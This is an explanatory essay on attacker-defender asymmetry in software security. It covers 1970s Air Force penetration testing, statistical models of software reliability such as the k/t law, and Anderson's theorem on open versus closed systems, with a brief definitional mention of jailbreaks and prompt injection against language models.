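# Attacker-defender asymmetry in software security, from the first models to language models

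## The claim that defenders must find every flaw and attackers only one

In computer security, attacker-defender asymmetry is the idea that a defender must find every flaw in a system, while an attacker needs only one. Roger Schell, a US Air Force officer who had taken part in authorized break-ins to military computers, put the idea in nearly its modern form. *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979) describes a game of wits in which the designer must find and patch all the holes, while "the enemy need find (and exploit) but one remaining hole".

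If the claim is right without qualification, money spent on looking for flaws adds very little safety, because one leftover flaw undoes the work on all the others. How far it holds depends on several assumptions that people who repeat it rarely state. Most of these assumptions are already visible in the military work that produced the claim.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and patches

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language that other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs. Many companies sell only the binary. Outsiders can still study it, but that takes more work than studying source code.

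A bug is a defect that makes a program behave in a way its makers did not intend. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a bug that lets someone break a security rule, for instance by reading a file they are not allowed to read. Few bugs are vulnerabilities, since most crash a program or misplace a column without helping an attacker. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson guessed, for the sake of an example, that perhaps 1% of the bugs in a large operating system are critical to security. A patch is a change to the program that removes a flaw, and it protects only the people who install it.

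A bug triggered by one combination of inputs in a billion will hardly ever trouble an honest user, but an attacker will look for that combination and, having found it, can use it as often as they like. Schell's article gives an example from Multics, a shared operating system that Honeywell sold and that was highly regarded for its security. Multics checked whether a user had the right to make a request before carrying it out, but the user could alter the request between the two steps, and Multics would carry out the altered version. Hardly anyone would do this by chance, so the system could run for years without a sign of trouble. Schell distrusted single-number estimates of the probability of a threat because they tend to treat a planned break-in as a random accident.

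### The Air Force break-ins

The military encountered this difference in the 1960s with the arrival of time-sharing, which let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals. Earlier machines had run one person's job after another's, but now, as MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, different users' programs and data were in main memory together. At a conference in 1967, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency, the US agency for codebreaking and secure communications, pointed out that some protection products then on the market stopped a program from writing outside its own area of memory but not from reading there. This kept a faulty program from overwriting someone else's work, but a spy only needs to read it. Peters advised treating every program as hostile.

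The Air Force wanted single computers that could hold secret files and also serve people not cleared to see them. In February 1972 Schell, then a major, commissioned a study of the problem from James P. Anderson, a computer consultant, who worked on a panel of ten people from universities, industry and government. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) estimated that doing without such machines cost about $100 million a year, because the Air Force was buying separate computers for separate jobs, saving classified work for the night shift, and clearing every user for the most highly classified material on the machine.

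The panel's evidence came largely from "tiger teams", groups with permission to try to break into a system. None of the known attempts had failed. James Anderson attributed this to commercial designers, who had assumed a benign setting and built controls to contain accidents and errors. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) gives a more structural reason. The hardware confined an ordinary user's program to its own memory, but it usually suspended that check while the operating system was running, even on the user's behalf. Operating systems of the day ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and most of that code had unrestricted access to the machine. All of it had to be correct, because a mistake anywhere might give an attacker control of the whole system.

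The obvious response was to let the teams break in, repair the flaws they found, and repeat until they found none. Engineers later called this "penetrate and patch". James Anderson thought it futile for the Air Force's purposes, partly because what a team finds depends on who is on it. Repairing the flaws a team finds gives no assurance that it found them all, and if a team fails to break in, the only safe conclusion is that nobody knows whether the system is secure.

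The rest of his argument concerns money. The panel estimated what four courses of action would cost the owner of a system, and what it would then cost a malicious user to break in:

| Course of action | Cost to the owner, per system | Cost to break in |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5 to 2.5 million | $100,000 to $250,000 |
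| Redesign from scratch | $10 million | "blocked" |

On these figures, half a million dollars of repairs raises the attacker's costs by $5,000. The figures are estimates, and the last cell is closer to a hope because nobody had yet built such a system. Some experience supports the second row. After one successful break-in, the user and the manufacturer of a large system made over 250 changes to its operating system and tested the result, which took 10 to 15 person-years within six months. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of work. The panel's $8,000 estimate had allowed the attacker up to three months to find a remaining flaw, so if anything it overstated how much the repairs helped.

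Schell's own experience was similar. His teams worked as legitimate users with limited access, and every time they found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On one IBM machine they asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. Multics had the best security design of any system they met, and they broke into that too. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell) reports on a study of it that ran from March 1972 to June 1973. Honeywell then produced a new Multics computer that corrected all the implementation flaws the team had reported, but the corrections introduced a new flaw, and the team used it to break in again. Even known flaws could stay open for a while. In February 1974 an MIT computer scientist was circulating the sixth edition of a list of verified holes awaiting repair, which *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974) presents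 as routine housekeeping.

Schell gave several reasons why this kept happening. New people tended to find new holes, even after earlier teams had found all they could, and a real attacker would presumably be a new person. Holes came from oversights in a hard design problem, not from stupidity, so the repairs were likely to contain oversights too. The work did not require rare talent, since junior professionals consistently succeeded when assigned to it. An attacker could also practise on a similar computer elsewhere and approach the real target only once the method worked.

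These accounts are not independent, since Schell commissioned the 1972 study, joined the break-ins, and in 1979 was arguing for a development programme that the Air Force had just ended. He also warned against inferring from his examples which flaws were common. The break-ins do establish that every system the teams tried had at least one usable flaw. They are a poor guide to which system was better, because a team that needs only one flaw will succeed against a good design as well as a bad one. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, still judged Multics more secure than other systems of its day and than those of 2002.

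Schell's famous sentence was a criticism of one method, hunting for flaws across a whole operating system. He and James Anderson saw the asymmetry as a reason to make the thing to be defended smaller. They thought that defenders could win if they stopped hunting for flaws in this way and moved the security functions into a small core, the "security kernel". James Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism at its centre: nobody can tamper with it, every request for data or programs passes through it, and it is small enough to test completely. The operating system on the Air Force's Honeywell machines had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, while Schell described a typical kernel as ten to twenty small subroutines.

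### Ten flaws

A small calculation gives the claim a definite size. Suppose a program contains n flaws, and that in any hour of searching a person has a chance p of finding each of them. The chance of missing a given flaw for one hour is 1 − p, and for a hours it is (1 − p)^a. The chance of missing all n flaws for a hours is that number multiplied by itself n times, which is (1 − p)^(na). So an attacker who searches for a hours holds at least one flaw with probability

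1 − (1 − p)^(na).

A defender who searches for d hours has found any given flaw with probability 1 − (1 − p)^d. To be safe the defender needs all of them, and the probability of that is

(1 − (1 − p)^d)^n.

If a program has ten flaws and each side has a 1% chance per hour of finding each one, the attacker has an even chance of finding at least one after about 7 hours. The defender needs about 270 hours, nearly forty times as long, for an even chance of finding all ten. If both stop at 69 hours, the defender has found five on average and has about one chance in a thousand of having found all ten, which is also the attacker's chance of having found none.

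The gap depends heavily on n. With one flaw, both sides need 69 hours. With a hundred flaws, the attacker needs about 40 minutes and the defender about 495 hours. The attacker's time shrinks in proportion to the number of flaws, while the defender's grows only with its logarithm, so most of the widening comes from the attacker's task getting easier. The argument for the kernel rests on this arithmetic. The formula also understates the defender's difficulty in one respect, because it assumes n is known. A real defender who has found ten flaws cannot tell whether there is an eleventh, which was James Anderson's point about tiger teams that find nothing.

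The calculation rests on assumptions, and the 1970s record already puts some of them in doubt:

- The stock of flaws is fixed. Nobody adds any, and the defender's repairs take none away from the attacker, who searches as if the program were untouched. Honeywell's corrections to Multics removed flaws and created at least one.
- Finds are independent. Finding one flaw makes no other flaw easier to find, and what one side finds has no bearing on what the other side finds. Yet flaws often come in families. Ross Anderson suggested that if half the security-critical bugs in a product were of one type, a new compiler might remove them all at once.
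- Both sides search equally well and have the same hours available. In practice either side may have more people, more time or the source code, though Ross Anderson's imaginary product with a million bugs is meant to show that even an enormous advantage in hours may not save the defender. Some flaws are also much easier for one side. Schell's team planted a secret entrance in Multics, fewer than 10 instructions among 100,000, and the manufacturer could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked.
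- One flaw is enough. This was close to true in 1972, when nearly all of the operating system ran with full privileges.
- Nothing else stands in the attacker's way: no second barrier, nobody watching, and no cost to getting caught. Layered defences break this assumption, provided the layers hold up separately. Multics kept a record of unauthorised access, and Schell's team, once inside, simply edited itself out of it.

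Later models of the contest each change one of these assumptions, and their results differ considerably depending on which one.

People now make the same claim about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which anyone can address in ordinary language. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or built it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model act against its user or operator. According to this version of the claim, the developer must anticipate every wording that would work, while the attacker needs only one.

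## Why testing removes rare bugs so slowly, 1984 to 2001

In the ten-flaw calculation, every flaw was equally likely to turn up in an hour of searching, but for real bugs that likelihood varies by factors of thousands. Ed Adams published evidence of this in 1984, in a study of nine of IBM's most widely used software products. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reports that Adams examined every failure report for these products over several years and traced each one to its origin. He wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for bugs that had not yet affected them.

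Adams grouped the bugs by mean time to failure, which here means how long one customer would use the product, on average, before a given bug made it fail. The longest class was 5,000 years. IBM could see such bugs only because it had so many customers, since ten thousand installations would between them run into each one about twice a year. Averaged over the nine products, the figures were:

| Mean time to failure of the bug, in years of one customer's use | Share of all fixes | Share of the failures a typical user would see |
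|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column follows from the other two. One bug that strikes every 1.58 years causes as many failures as about 3,000 bugs that each strike every 5,000 years. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) pointed out in *Cleanroom Software Engineering* that IBM could therefore remove more than 60% of the errors in a product and lower its failure rate by less than 3%. The pattern hardly varied across the nine products, with the rarest class making up between 31% and 34% of the fixes in each.

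Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing bugs came from a small number of frequent ones, which turned up early in a product's life. Once a product had seen some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer was better off waiting for a failure than installing every fix. This is sensible advice for customers who face no attackers, but most of the skipped fixes are for rare bugs, which an attacker can trigger on purpose. Adams's table does not show how many of the rare bugs were vulnerabilities, and its failure rates come from ordinary use, so they do not directly measure how long an attacker would need to find one.

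### Testing for as long as the program must run

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much testing it takes to show that a program is safe enough to fly an aircraft. The usual requirement was a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. One in a billion over ten hours means a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. To see one failure at that rate, testers would have to run one copy for over a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

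Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by recording how the failure rate falls as testers remove bugs and then extending the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six small programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once testers had removed 23 bugs. But by then it would fail so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

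The resulting rule is that a system needs about as many hours of testing as its target mean time to failure. Butler and Finelli proposed it as a limit on evidence, since a program might be more reliable than its testers can show. A stronger version, that the program usually is no more reliable than its testers can show, needs an argument about the program's bugs.

### How many small exponentials add up to k/t

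That argument came from a businessman, a computer scientist and a physicist: Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. Robert Brady's company sold software to investment banks, and the Anderson is Ross Anderson. They did the work in 1995 and 1996 and started from a puzzle. The behaviour of a single bug was well understood. If a bug makes a fraction ε of random tests fail, the chance that it survives t tests undetected is

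e^(−εt).

A bug that causes a failure once in a thousand tests has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand of them. Whole programs improve much more slowly. Measurements on large systems, beginning with Adams's, showed that the chance of failure on the t-th test falls only as k/t, where k is a constant. To make such a system ten times as reliable, testers must do ten times as much testing in total.

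Half of the explanation is a limit on how bad things can be. Let E be the chance that the next test fails, N₀ the number of bugs at the start and N the number left after t tests. Each failure leads the programmers to a bug, which they remove, so bugs disappear at the rate E. As they disappear, E can only fall. The present failure rate is therefore no higher than the average rate so far, which is the number of bugs removed divided by the number of tests:

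E ≤ (N₀ − N)/t.

So the product Et stays below N₀. If k is the largest value of Et, then E ≤ k/t, and the mean time to failure after t tests is at least t/k. Brady and colleagues derive the same limit by treating 1/t as the program's temperature and Et + N as its entropy, as in thermodynamics.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, had published a sharper limit in December 1996, and Brady and colleagues learned of it from a conference referee. They credit it in their preface, while noting that their own proof needs less restrictive assumptions. As *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) sets out the reasoning, Bishop and Bloomfield assume that the mix of inputs stays the same and that removing one bug leaves the failure rates of the others alone. After t hours of use, a bug with rate ε adds on average ε·e^(−εt) to the failure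 rate. Frequent bugs add little, because testers have almost certainly removed them. Very rare bugs add little because they hardly ever strike. The worst case lies in between, at ε = 1/t, where the bug adds 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. A program that began with N bugs therefore fails at a rate of at most

N/(et).

With 1,000 bugs at the start and 10,000 hours of testing, this guarantees a mean time to failure of only 27 hours. It also shows which bugs are most likely to cause trouble at any moment. After 10,000 hours, they are the ones that strike about once in 10,000 hours.

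### What k means

A limit on the failure rate does not yet explain why large programs sit close to it. For that, a program must contain bugs of every degree of rarity, so that as testers clear out one group, a rarer group takes its place as the main cause of failures. Brady and colleagues describe the spread by a function ρ(ε), the density of bugs with failure rate ε, and conclude that over the relevant range

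ρ(ε) ≈ k/ε.

To get the failure rate of the whole program, take the bugs at each rate ε, multiply by that rate and by their chance of surviving t tests, and add up over all rates:

E = ∫ ε · (k/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = k ∫ e^(−εt) dε = k/t.

Each bug with failure rate ε adds ε to the total failure rate, and the number of such bugs is proportional to 1/ε, so the two factors cancel. Summing the remaining exponentials over all rates gives k/t, where t is the testing time and k is a constant.

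On this spread, every tenfold range of rarity contains the same number of bugs, 2.3k (2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10). For example, as many bugs strike once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours as once in 1,000 to 10,000. Each time testers multiply their total testing by ten, they find another 2.3k bugs. Suppose k is 100 and each test takes an hour. The program fails every 10 hours after 1,000 hours of testing, and every 100 hours after 10,000. Reaching a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours takes a million hours of testing, and each tenfold increase along the way turns up about 230 bugs. Butler and Finelli's one-for-one rule is the case k = 1, so it is optimistic for a big program, where k is larger.

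The law holds only while the number of tests is much larger than the number of bugs and much smaller than the number of possible inputs. Most real testing falls inside this range. Testers run more tests than there are bugs, since a program probably has fewer bugs than lines of code, and nobody can try every input to a large program. The law fails for small programs with only a few bugs, where the failure rate depends on the last few bugs left and drops exponentially.

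The step from "at most k/t" to "about k/t" is the weaker part of the proof. Brady and colleagues argue that a departure from k that fades quickly soon amounts to less than one bug, and that one that changes slowly can be treated as constant. They then derive k/ε by working out which distribution of bugs would produce k/t. The two formulas therefore make the same claim, and evidence for it has to come from counts of real bugs.

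Adams's table is such a count. Each of his classes has a failure rate about 3.2 times that of the next rarer class, so a k/ε spread would put the same number of bugs in each. The two rarest classes come close, at 33.4% and 28.2%. The shares then shrink, and towards the frequent end each class holds at most half as many bugs as the one before. Brady and colleagues describe this as a shift from ε^(−1.5) among the more frequent bugs to ε^(−1) among the rare ones, and call the agreement good. The agreement is good for rare bugs, which are the ones left in a well-tested program. For the frequent ones, the same integral gives a failure rate that falls as 1/√t, so a hundred times as much testing would cut it only tenfold.

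The opposite correction is also possible. Bishop and Bloomfield's later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, starts from research suggesting that failure rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and derives a less pessimistic limit than their first. A bell curve thins out at the very rare end, so with enough testing the failure rate would eventually fall faster than k/t. Adams's rarest class was still his largest, so any such thinning would be among bugs too rare for even IBM's customers to have run into.

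The derivation also assumes that each failure leads to one clean fix, but some repairs are faulty. Brady and colleagues consider a version in which the number of bugs falls by only 0.85 for each failure, and the result is much the same. Cobb and Mills read Adams's study more gloomily, with most failures traced back to an earlier attempt at a fix. They had some reason to stress this point, since they were promoting Cleanroom, a method that replaces programmers' debugging with logical proofs of correctness.

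### Why the next tester finds bugs

The tests so far have been random samples of everything the program can do, but actual testers concentrate on what they know or expect people to use. Suppose a program divides cleanly into ten equal parts, and a team runs 10,000 tests on one of them. That part becomes as reliable as if the team had spread 100,000 tests over the whole program, because k is proportional to the range of behaviour tested. The team measures a failure rate of k/100,000, but the other nine parts are as buggy as they were before testing.

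The team's measurements are therefore almost useless for predicting how the program will perform for somebody who uses it differently. Brady and colleagues had seen in their own work that a debugging team improves a program quickly and then reaches diminishing returns, but a new tester who takes over often finds important bugs quite soon. Under their "Murphy's law", debugging removes only as many bugs as it must for the program to pass its tests, and leaves all the rest, which can cause failures when the pattern of use changes. They recommend that different testers work in parallel, since each then finds bugs at a higher rate than if they took turns on the same program.

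Schell had noticed the same thing in his break-in teams, where new people tended to find new holes. An attacker is in effect the next tester, and has a strong interest in the parts that earlier testers neglected.

Even if attacker and defender draw their inputs in the same way, the defender must test for k hours to add one hour to the attacker's work. Brady and colleagues point out that their equations also apply to a single type of bug, provided there are enough of that type, so k here counts only vulnerabilities. After the defender has tested for t hours and repaired the vulnerabilities found, an attacker needs t/k hours on average to find the next one. With k at 100, the defender must test for 100 hours to add one hour to the attacker's work, which happens to be the ratio in the 1972 Air Force estimates for repairing known flaws. Testing does work in this model, since doubling it doubles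 the attacker's average time, but it is very inefficient unless k is small.

### A million bugs

Ross Anderson illustrated the argument with a story in 2001. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into the British Army's computer to get a list of informers. Brian's job is to stop him by learning of each bug before Paddy does. The army's software has 1,000,000 bugs, each with a mean time to failure of 1,000,000,000 hours. Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together allow him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

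The paper says that after a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian 100,000, and that the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is 10%. Two of these numbers do not follow from the premises. A million bugs that each strike once in a billion hours make the software fail, taken together, once in 1,000 hours. So Paddy finds one bug a year, as the paper says. Brian finds 10,000,000 / 1,000 = 10,000 bugs, a tenth of the printed figure. The chance that any given bug is among them is

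1 − e^(−10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000) = 1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 1%.

The printed figures would be about right if Brian had 100,000,000 hours a year, so a zero has probably gone missing somewhere.

The paper then says that Brian will find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy will have found nine more. Even at 10% a year, Brian would have only about a 65% chance of finding it in that time. At the correct 1% a year, his chance is less than one in ten. He would need about 69 years for an even chance, and his 10,000,000 hours of testing a year already take some 5,000 full-time staff. After ten years Paddy has found about ten bugs, and Brian has missed about nine of them. The correction therefore favours the attacker, and it doesn't change Ross Anderson's conclusion that a modestly funded attacker can break anything large and complex, because different testers find different bugs.

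Even if Brian's search goes well, he has the further problem that he would be sending the vendor 27 bug reports a day, all year. Ross Anderson jokes that Microsoft would have blocked his messages long before then.

The example favours Paddy because it gives every bug the same failure rate, which Ross Anderson admits is a simplification. Under this assumption, Brian's second year of testing removes another 1% of the bugs and hardly slows Paddy. With the k/ε spread, doubling Brian's total hours would halve the number of bugs Paddy finds in a year. The equal-rate version is easier to follow, but it makes the defender's work look more hopeless than it is under the law the example is meant to illustrate.

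### Three ways to escape

Ross Anderson considered three ways out of what he called a statistical trap. One is that few bugs matter for security. If only 1% of the million bugs are security-critical, Paddy's 1,000 hours a year will find him a useful one once a century on average. To expect one a year, he needs 100 volunteers or, more realistically, other groups to trade information with. The volunteers would work 100,000 hours a year between them. Brian finds 100 vulnerabilities in the same year, but the chance that they include the one the volunteers found is still 1%. The disparity in hours has dropped from 10,000:1 to 100:1, but Brian's side must still work many times more hours than the attackers.

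Another remedy is a single fix that removes a whole class of flaws. His example is the stack overflow, in which a program writes more data into a temporary storage area than it can hold, and the excess overwrites memory that controls what the program does next. If a new compiler removed half the security-critical bugs, Brian would need 69 fewer years of testing. But attackers would need only twice as many hours to find each vulnerability, since they could keep looking for the other half. To raise that time to the 10,000,000 hours Brian spends each year, class-wide fixes would have to remove 99% of the security-critical bugs.

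The remaining solution is the small security kernel that Schell and James Anderson had wanted. The statistical argument applies only to systems with many different vulnerabilities, and a small kernel would have few. In a small enough kernel, the failure rate falls exponentially with testing, so the defender's advantage in testing hours makes a difference.

Ross Anderson thought it unlikely that vendors would build such a core soon, for commercial reasons. A platform wins its market by attracting application developers, and strict security makes their work harder. Early buyers and developers attract others, so vendors benefit from shipping quickly and fixing problems later. Windows NT had access controls, but he observed that most of its applications either ran with full administrator privileges or needed similarly dangerous services switched on. A flaw in almost any of them could be as useful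 to an attacker as a flaw in the operating system itself.

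## The theorem that openness helps both sides equally, 2002 to 2010

The k/t law measures testing in hours, and both testers and attackers presumably get more out of an hour if they can read the source code than if they can only try inputs on the binary. By 2002, people had long argued about whether publishing the code helps one side more than the other. Supporters of open source software, whose makers publish the code, relied on Eric Raymond's slogan that "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow". Opponents pointed out that attackers can search the code for bugs too. Cryptographers had settled a similar question in the nineteenth century by assuming that the enemy knows how a cipher works and lacks only the key.

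Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), a paper for a conference in Toulouse, that openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He expanded the argument in a 2005 book chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. By "open" and "closed" he meant only that flaws are easier or harder to find, so a law against reporting defects can close a system much as withholding the code does.

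### Why the search difficulty cancels

The search-difficulty factor, λ, is how many times harder it is to find flaws without the source code than with it. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems.

Suppose testers with the source code have worked on a program for t hours. Anyone who goes on searching with the source code will find flaws at the rate k/t. An attacker without it is λ times slower and finds them at k/(λt), so hiding the code seems to make the attack λ times harder. But if the testers didn't have the code either, their t hours were worth only t/λ, and they left more flaws behind. The attacker's rate is then

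(1/λ) · k/(t/λ) = k/t,

which is what it would have been if everyone had had the code.

For example, let k be 100, t 10,000 hours and λ 5. In the open system, the attacker finds a flaw every 100 hours. In the closed system, the testers have done the equivalent of 2,000 hours of open testing, so an attacker with the source code would find a flaw every 20 hours. Without the source code, the attacker takes five times as long, which is 100 hours, the same as in the open system.

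The sum over individual flaws gives the same answer. A flaw that someone with the source code would hit at the rate ε now turns up at the rate ε/λ, and its chance of surviving t hours of testing is e^(−εt/λ). With the k/ε spread of flaws, the total rate is

∫ (ε/λ) · (k/ε) · e^(−εt/λ) dε = k/t.

The closed system ends up with more flaws. Brady and colleagues showed that the number of flaws testers find grows as k times the logarithm of their effective hours, so the closed system's testers find k·ln λ fewer, or about 160 in the example. But those extra flaws are harder for the attacker to reach, and the two effects cancel exactly.

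The chapter's first equation mistakenly gives the failure rate as the sum of e^(−E_i t) over the remaining bugs, where E_i is the failure rate of bug i. That sum is the expected number of bugs left. The failure rate is the sum of E_i e^(−E_i t), which weights each term by the chance that the next test triggers that bug. The chapter's appendix includes this weight, as do Brady and colleagues, so the error doesn't affect the theorem.

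Anderson meant that the choice between open and closed systems makes no difference in the long run under ideal conditions. The theorem caused what he called consternation, because people took it to mean that open systems are never better. Attack and defence are not evenly matched in the model, though it is easy to misread the theorem that way. According to The Register's *Open and closed security are roughly equivalent*, Anderson said in a London talk that attackers have a constant-factor advantage whether or not they can see the source code. In the model, that factor is k, the number of hours a defender must test to add one hour to the attacker's work.

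### When testers and attackers have different access

λ cancels because it applies to both sides. If testers work without the source code and attackers then get hold of it, for instance through a leak, the attackers find flaws at the rate λk/t. In the example, the leak cuts their time per flaw from 100 hours to 20. If the testers have the code and the attackers don't, the rate is k/(λt), and the attackers need 500 hours.

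Commercial software falls between these cases. The company's own staff test it with the source code for t₁ hours, and then outsiders try the binary for t₂ hours. The outsiders' work is worth t₂/λ hours with the code, so an attacker without the code finds flaws at the rate

(1/λ) · k/(t₁ + t₂/λ) = k/(λt₁ + t₂).

If t₁ is large, the vendor keeps most of the advantage of secrecy, but Anderson expected t₂ to be much larger. A big product might have dozens of testers inside the company and tens of thousands of volunteer beta testers, and he thought the volunteers would quickly swamp the staff's contribution even if λ were 100. If 50 staff each test for 1,000 hours, 50,000 volunteers match them after 100 hours each when λ is 100, and after 5 hours each when λ is 5.

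This treats an hour of a volunteer's time as an hour spent looking for vulnerabilities. Most volunteers are just using the program, which seldom turns up vulnerabilities. If only one volunteer hour in a thousand counts as a security test, then with λ at 5 each volunteer has to put in 5,000 hours to match the staff, and secrecy would protect the vendor for years. How well the theorem applies to commercial software therefore depends heavily on how much security testing outsiders do.

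### What the attacker holds and the defender has missed

Anderson's two papers stop at the failure rate. His assumptions also give the number of flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't, by a calculation that the papers do not contain. Suppose the defender has searched for D hours and repaired everything found, and the attacker has independently searched the original program for A hours with the same access. The attacker has found a flaw of rate ε with probability 1 − e^(−εA), and the defender has missed it with probability e^(−εD). Multiplying these by the density of flaws k/ε and adding up over all rates gives the expected number:

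∫ (k/ε) · (1 − e^(−εA)) · e^(−εD) dε = k·ln(1 + A/D).

Subtraction gives the same result. If the attacker and defender had pooled their work, they would have searched for A + D hours and found k·ln((A + D)/D) more flaws than the defender found alone. These extra flaws are the ones that only the attacker found.

| Defender's hours for each attacker hour | Expected flaws only the attacker has, k = 10 | The same, k = 100 |
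|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

When A is small compared with D, the formula is close to A · k/D, which is the attacker's hours times the failure rate left after the defender's work. With k at 10, the defender needs about 100 times the attacker's hours to keep the expected number below 0.1. A should include the hours of everyone who might attack, so a popular product needs far more defence than an obscure one.

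Only the ratio of A to D matters. Hiding the source code from both sides divides both numbers by λ and leaves the ratio unchanged, as in Anderson's theorem. Hiding it only from the attacker divides A alone by λ, which reduces the attacker's expected holdings by nearly the same factor when A is small.

The formula also weakens the claim that defenders must find every flaw. The program may still contain thousands of rare flaws that neither side has found, and the defender can tolerate those. But the defender must spend far more hours than the attacker, roughly k times as many, to bring the expected number of flaws that only the attacker has found down to one.

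### The comparison with auctions

Anderson took his approach to the theorem from economics. The revenue equivalence theorem states that, under ideal conditions, all standard types of auction bring the seller the same revenue on average. It covers sealed-bid auctions, auctions in which the price rises until one bidder is left, and even auctions in which the losers also pay. The revenue stays the same because bidders adapt to the rules the seller chooses.

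In practice, auction rules matter. When European governments sold radio spectrum to mobile phone companies, small differences in the rules went with huge differences in revenue. Britain and Denmark raised very large sums, while the Netherlands and Austria raised little. The ideal conditions of the revenue equivalence theorem had failed in several ways. The theorem assumes that a bidder is indifferent between a certain profit of $1 billion and an even chance of $2 billion, but an established phone company might overpay for fear that losing would threaten its existence. Bidders also found ways to signal to one another, and incumbents could scare off newcomers. Economists use the theorem as a list of conditions that may fail, and Anderson wanted security researchers to use his in the same way.

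His theorem requires that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent and identically distributed, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes them as soon as they are found. He described many ways in which these conditions fail. The comparison with auctions makes this part of his work look slightly stronger than it is, because he rarely estimated the size of an effect, and several of the effects could help either side.

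### What breaks the symmetry

The k/t law describes a program in equilibrium, and attackers can exploit the time it takes to get there. Anderson gave the example of an academic who publishes a new type of attack. Anyone can read the Linux source code to see whether the attack applies there, but checking Windows takes much more effort. Defenders also take time to fix flaws. According to Adams's study, IBM fixed a bug in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported it. Vendors save up fixes because testing and shipping them costs money, and customers put off installing them because a fix may break a critical system. Anderson thought such delays might be the dominant factor in network security at the time, since most attacks used flaws that already had a patch.

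Some delays are harder to justify. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine months arguing internally about which department was to blame. The US government preferred to hear about some flaws first so that its agencies could exploit them for a while.

New code keeps many programs from reaching equilibrium. Old code becomes more reliable with testing, so most failures come from what programmers have just added. Reliability stops improving if each release adds enough new code to cancel the gains from fixing bugs since the last one. Anderson thought this favoured open source, because companies add as many features as they can, while volunteers mostly write what they need. OpenOffice, the free rival to Microsoft's office software, was several years behind in features, which on this argument is good for its security. Access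 to source code makes it easier for an attacker to spot the new parts, but Anderson counted that as part of λ.

Correlated flaws can help either side. Most of the vulnerabilities reported in operating systems were stack overflows. At first this helped attackers, who could feed unsuitable inputs to one program after another and watch for crashes. Later, compiler changes and better training gave defenders the advantage. Correlated flaws favoured attackers in the processors that banks use to protect the PINs of cash machine cards. For some twenty years hardly anyone outside the payment industry examined these processors. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed quickly, and the technology became largely ineffective. Under the k/t law, a product would not fail this way, because each new flaw would take longer to find than the last.

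Testers' motives also matter. Evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than competitors, or students who want the glory. In the early 1990s, students in Germany put a great deal of energy into breaking the encryption on the Sky TV channel that carried *Star Trek*, because they had no legal way to watch the show.

Anderson tried to measure the combined effect of testers and code quality by comparing Windows with Linux. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. He reasoned that Windows should have had 10 to 20 times as much testing and been that much more reliable. Since it "clearly isn't", he concluded that Linux must have better code or more effective testers. The equal counts do not support this. Under the k/t law, the failure rate per hour of use is k/t. A system with 20 times as many users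 has a twentieth of the failure rate but 20 times the hours in which to fail, so the number of new flaws reported each year is the same. The law therefore predicts equal counts for two systems that are equally old and equally well written.

The objection closest to the original asymmetry claim is that attackers can concentrate their effort. Anderson compared them to bandits in the Wild West, who can gather to rob any one bank while the sheriff's men have to guard them all. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, so they are unlikely to examine Linux's smartcard drivers as closely as a hostile government might. Anderson replied that a large enough community may include someone happy to do almost any job, and that concentrating on one area helps attackers only if they are better than defenders at choosing it. The second argument holds only if defenders have spread their testing evenly, and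 it takes little skill to guess which parts of a program its developers found too dull to test thoroughly.

### A race for each flaw

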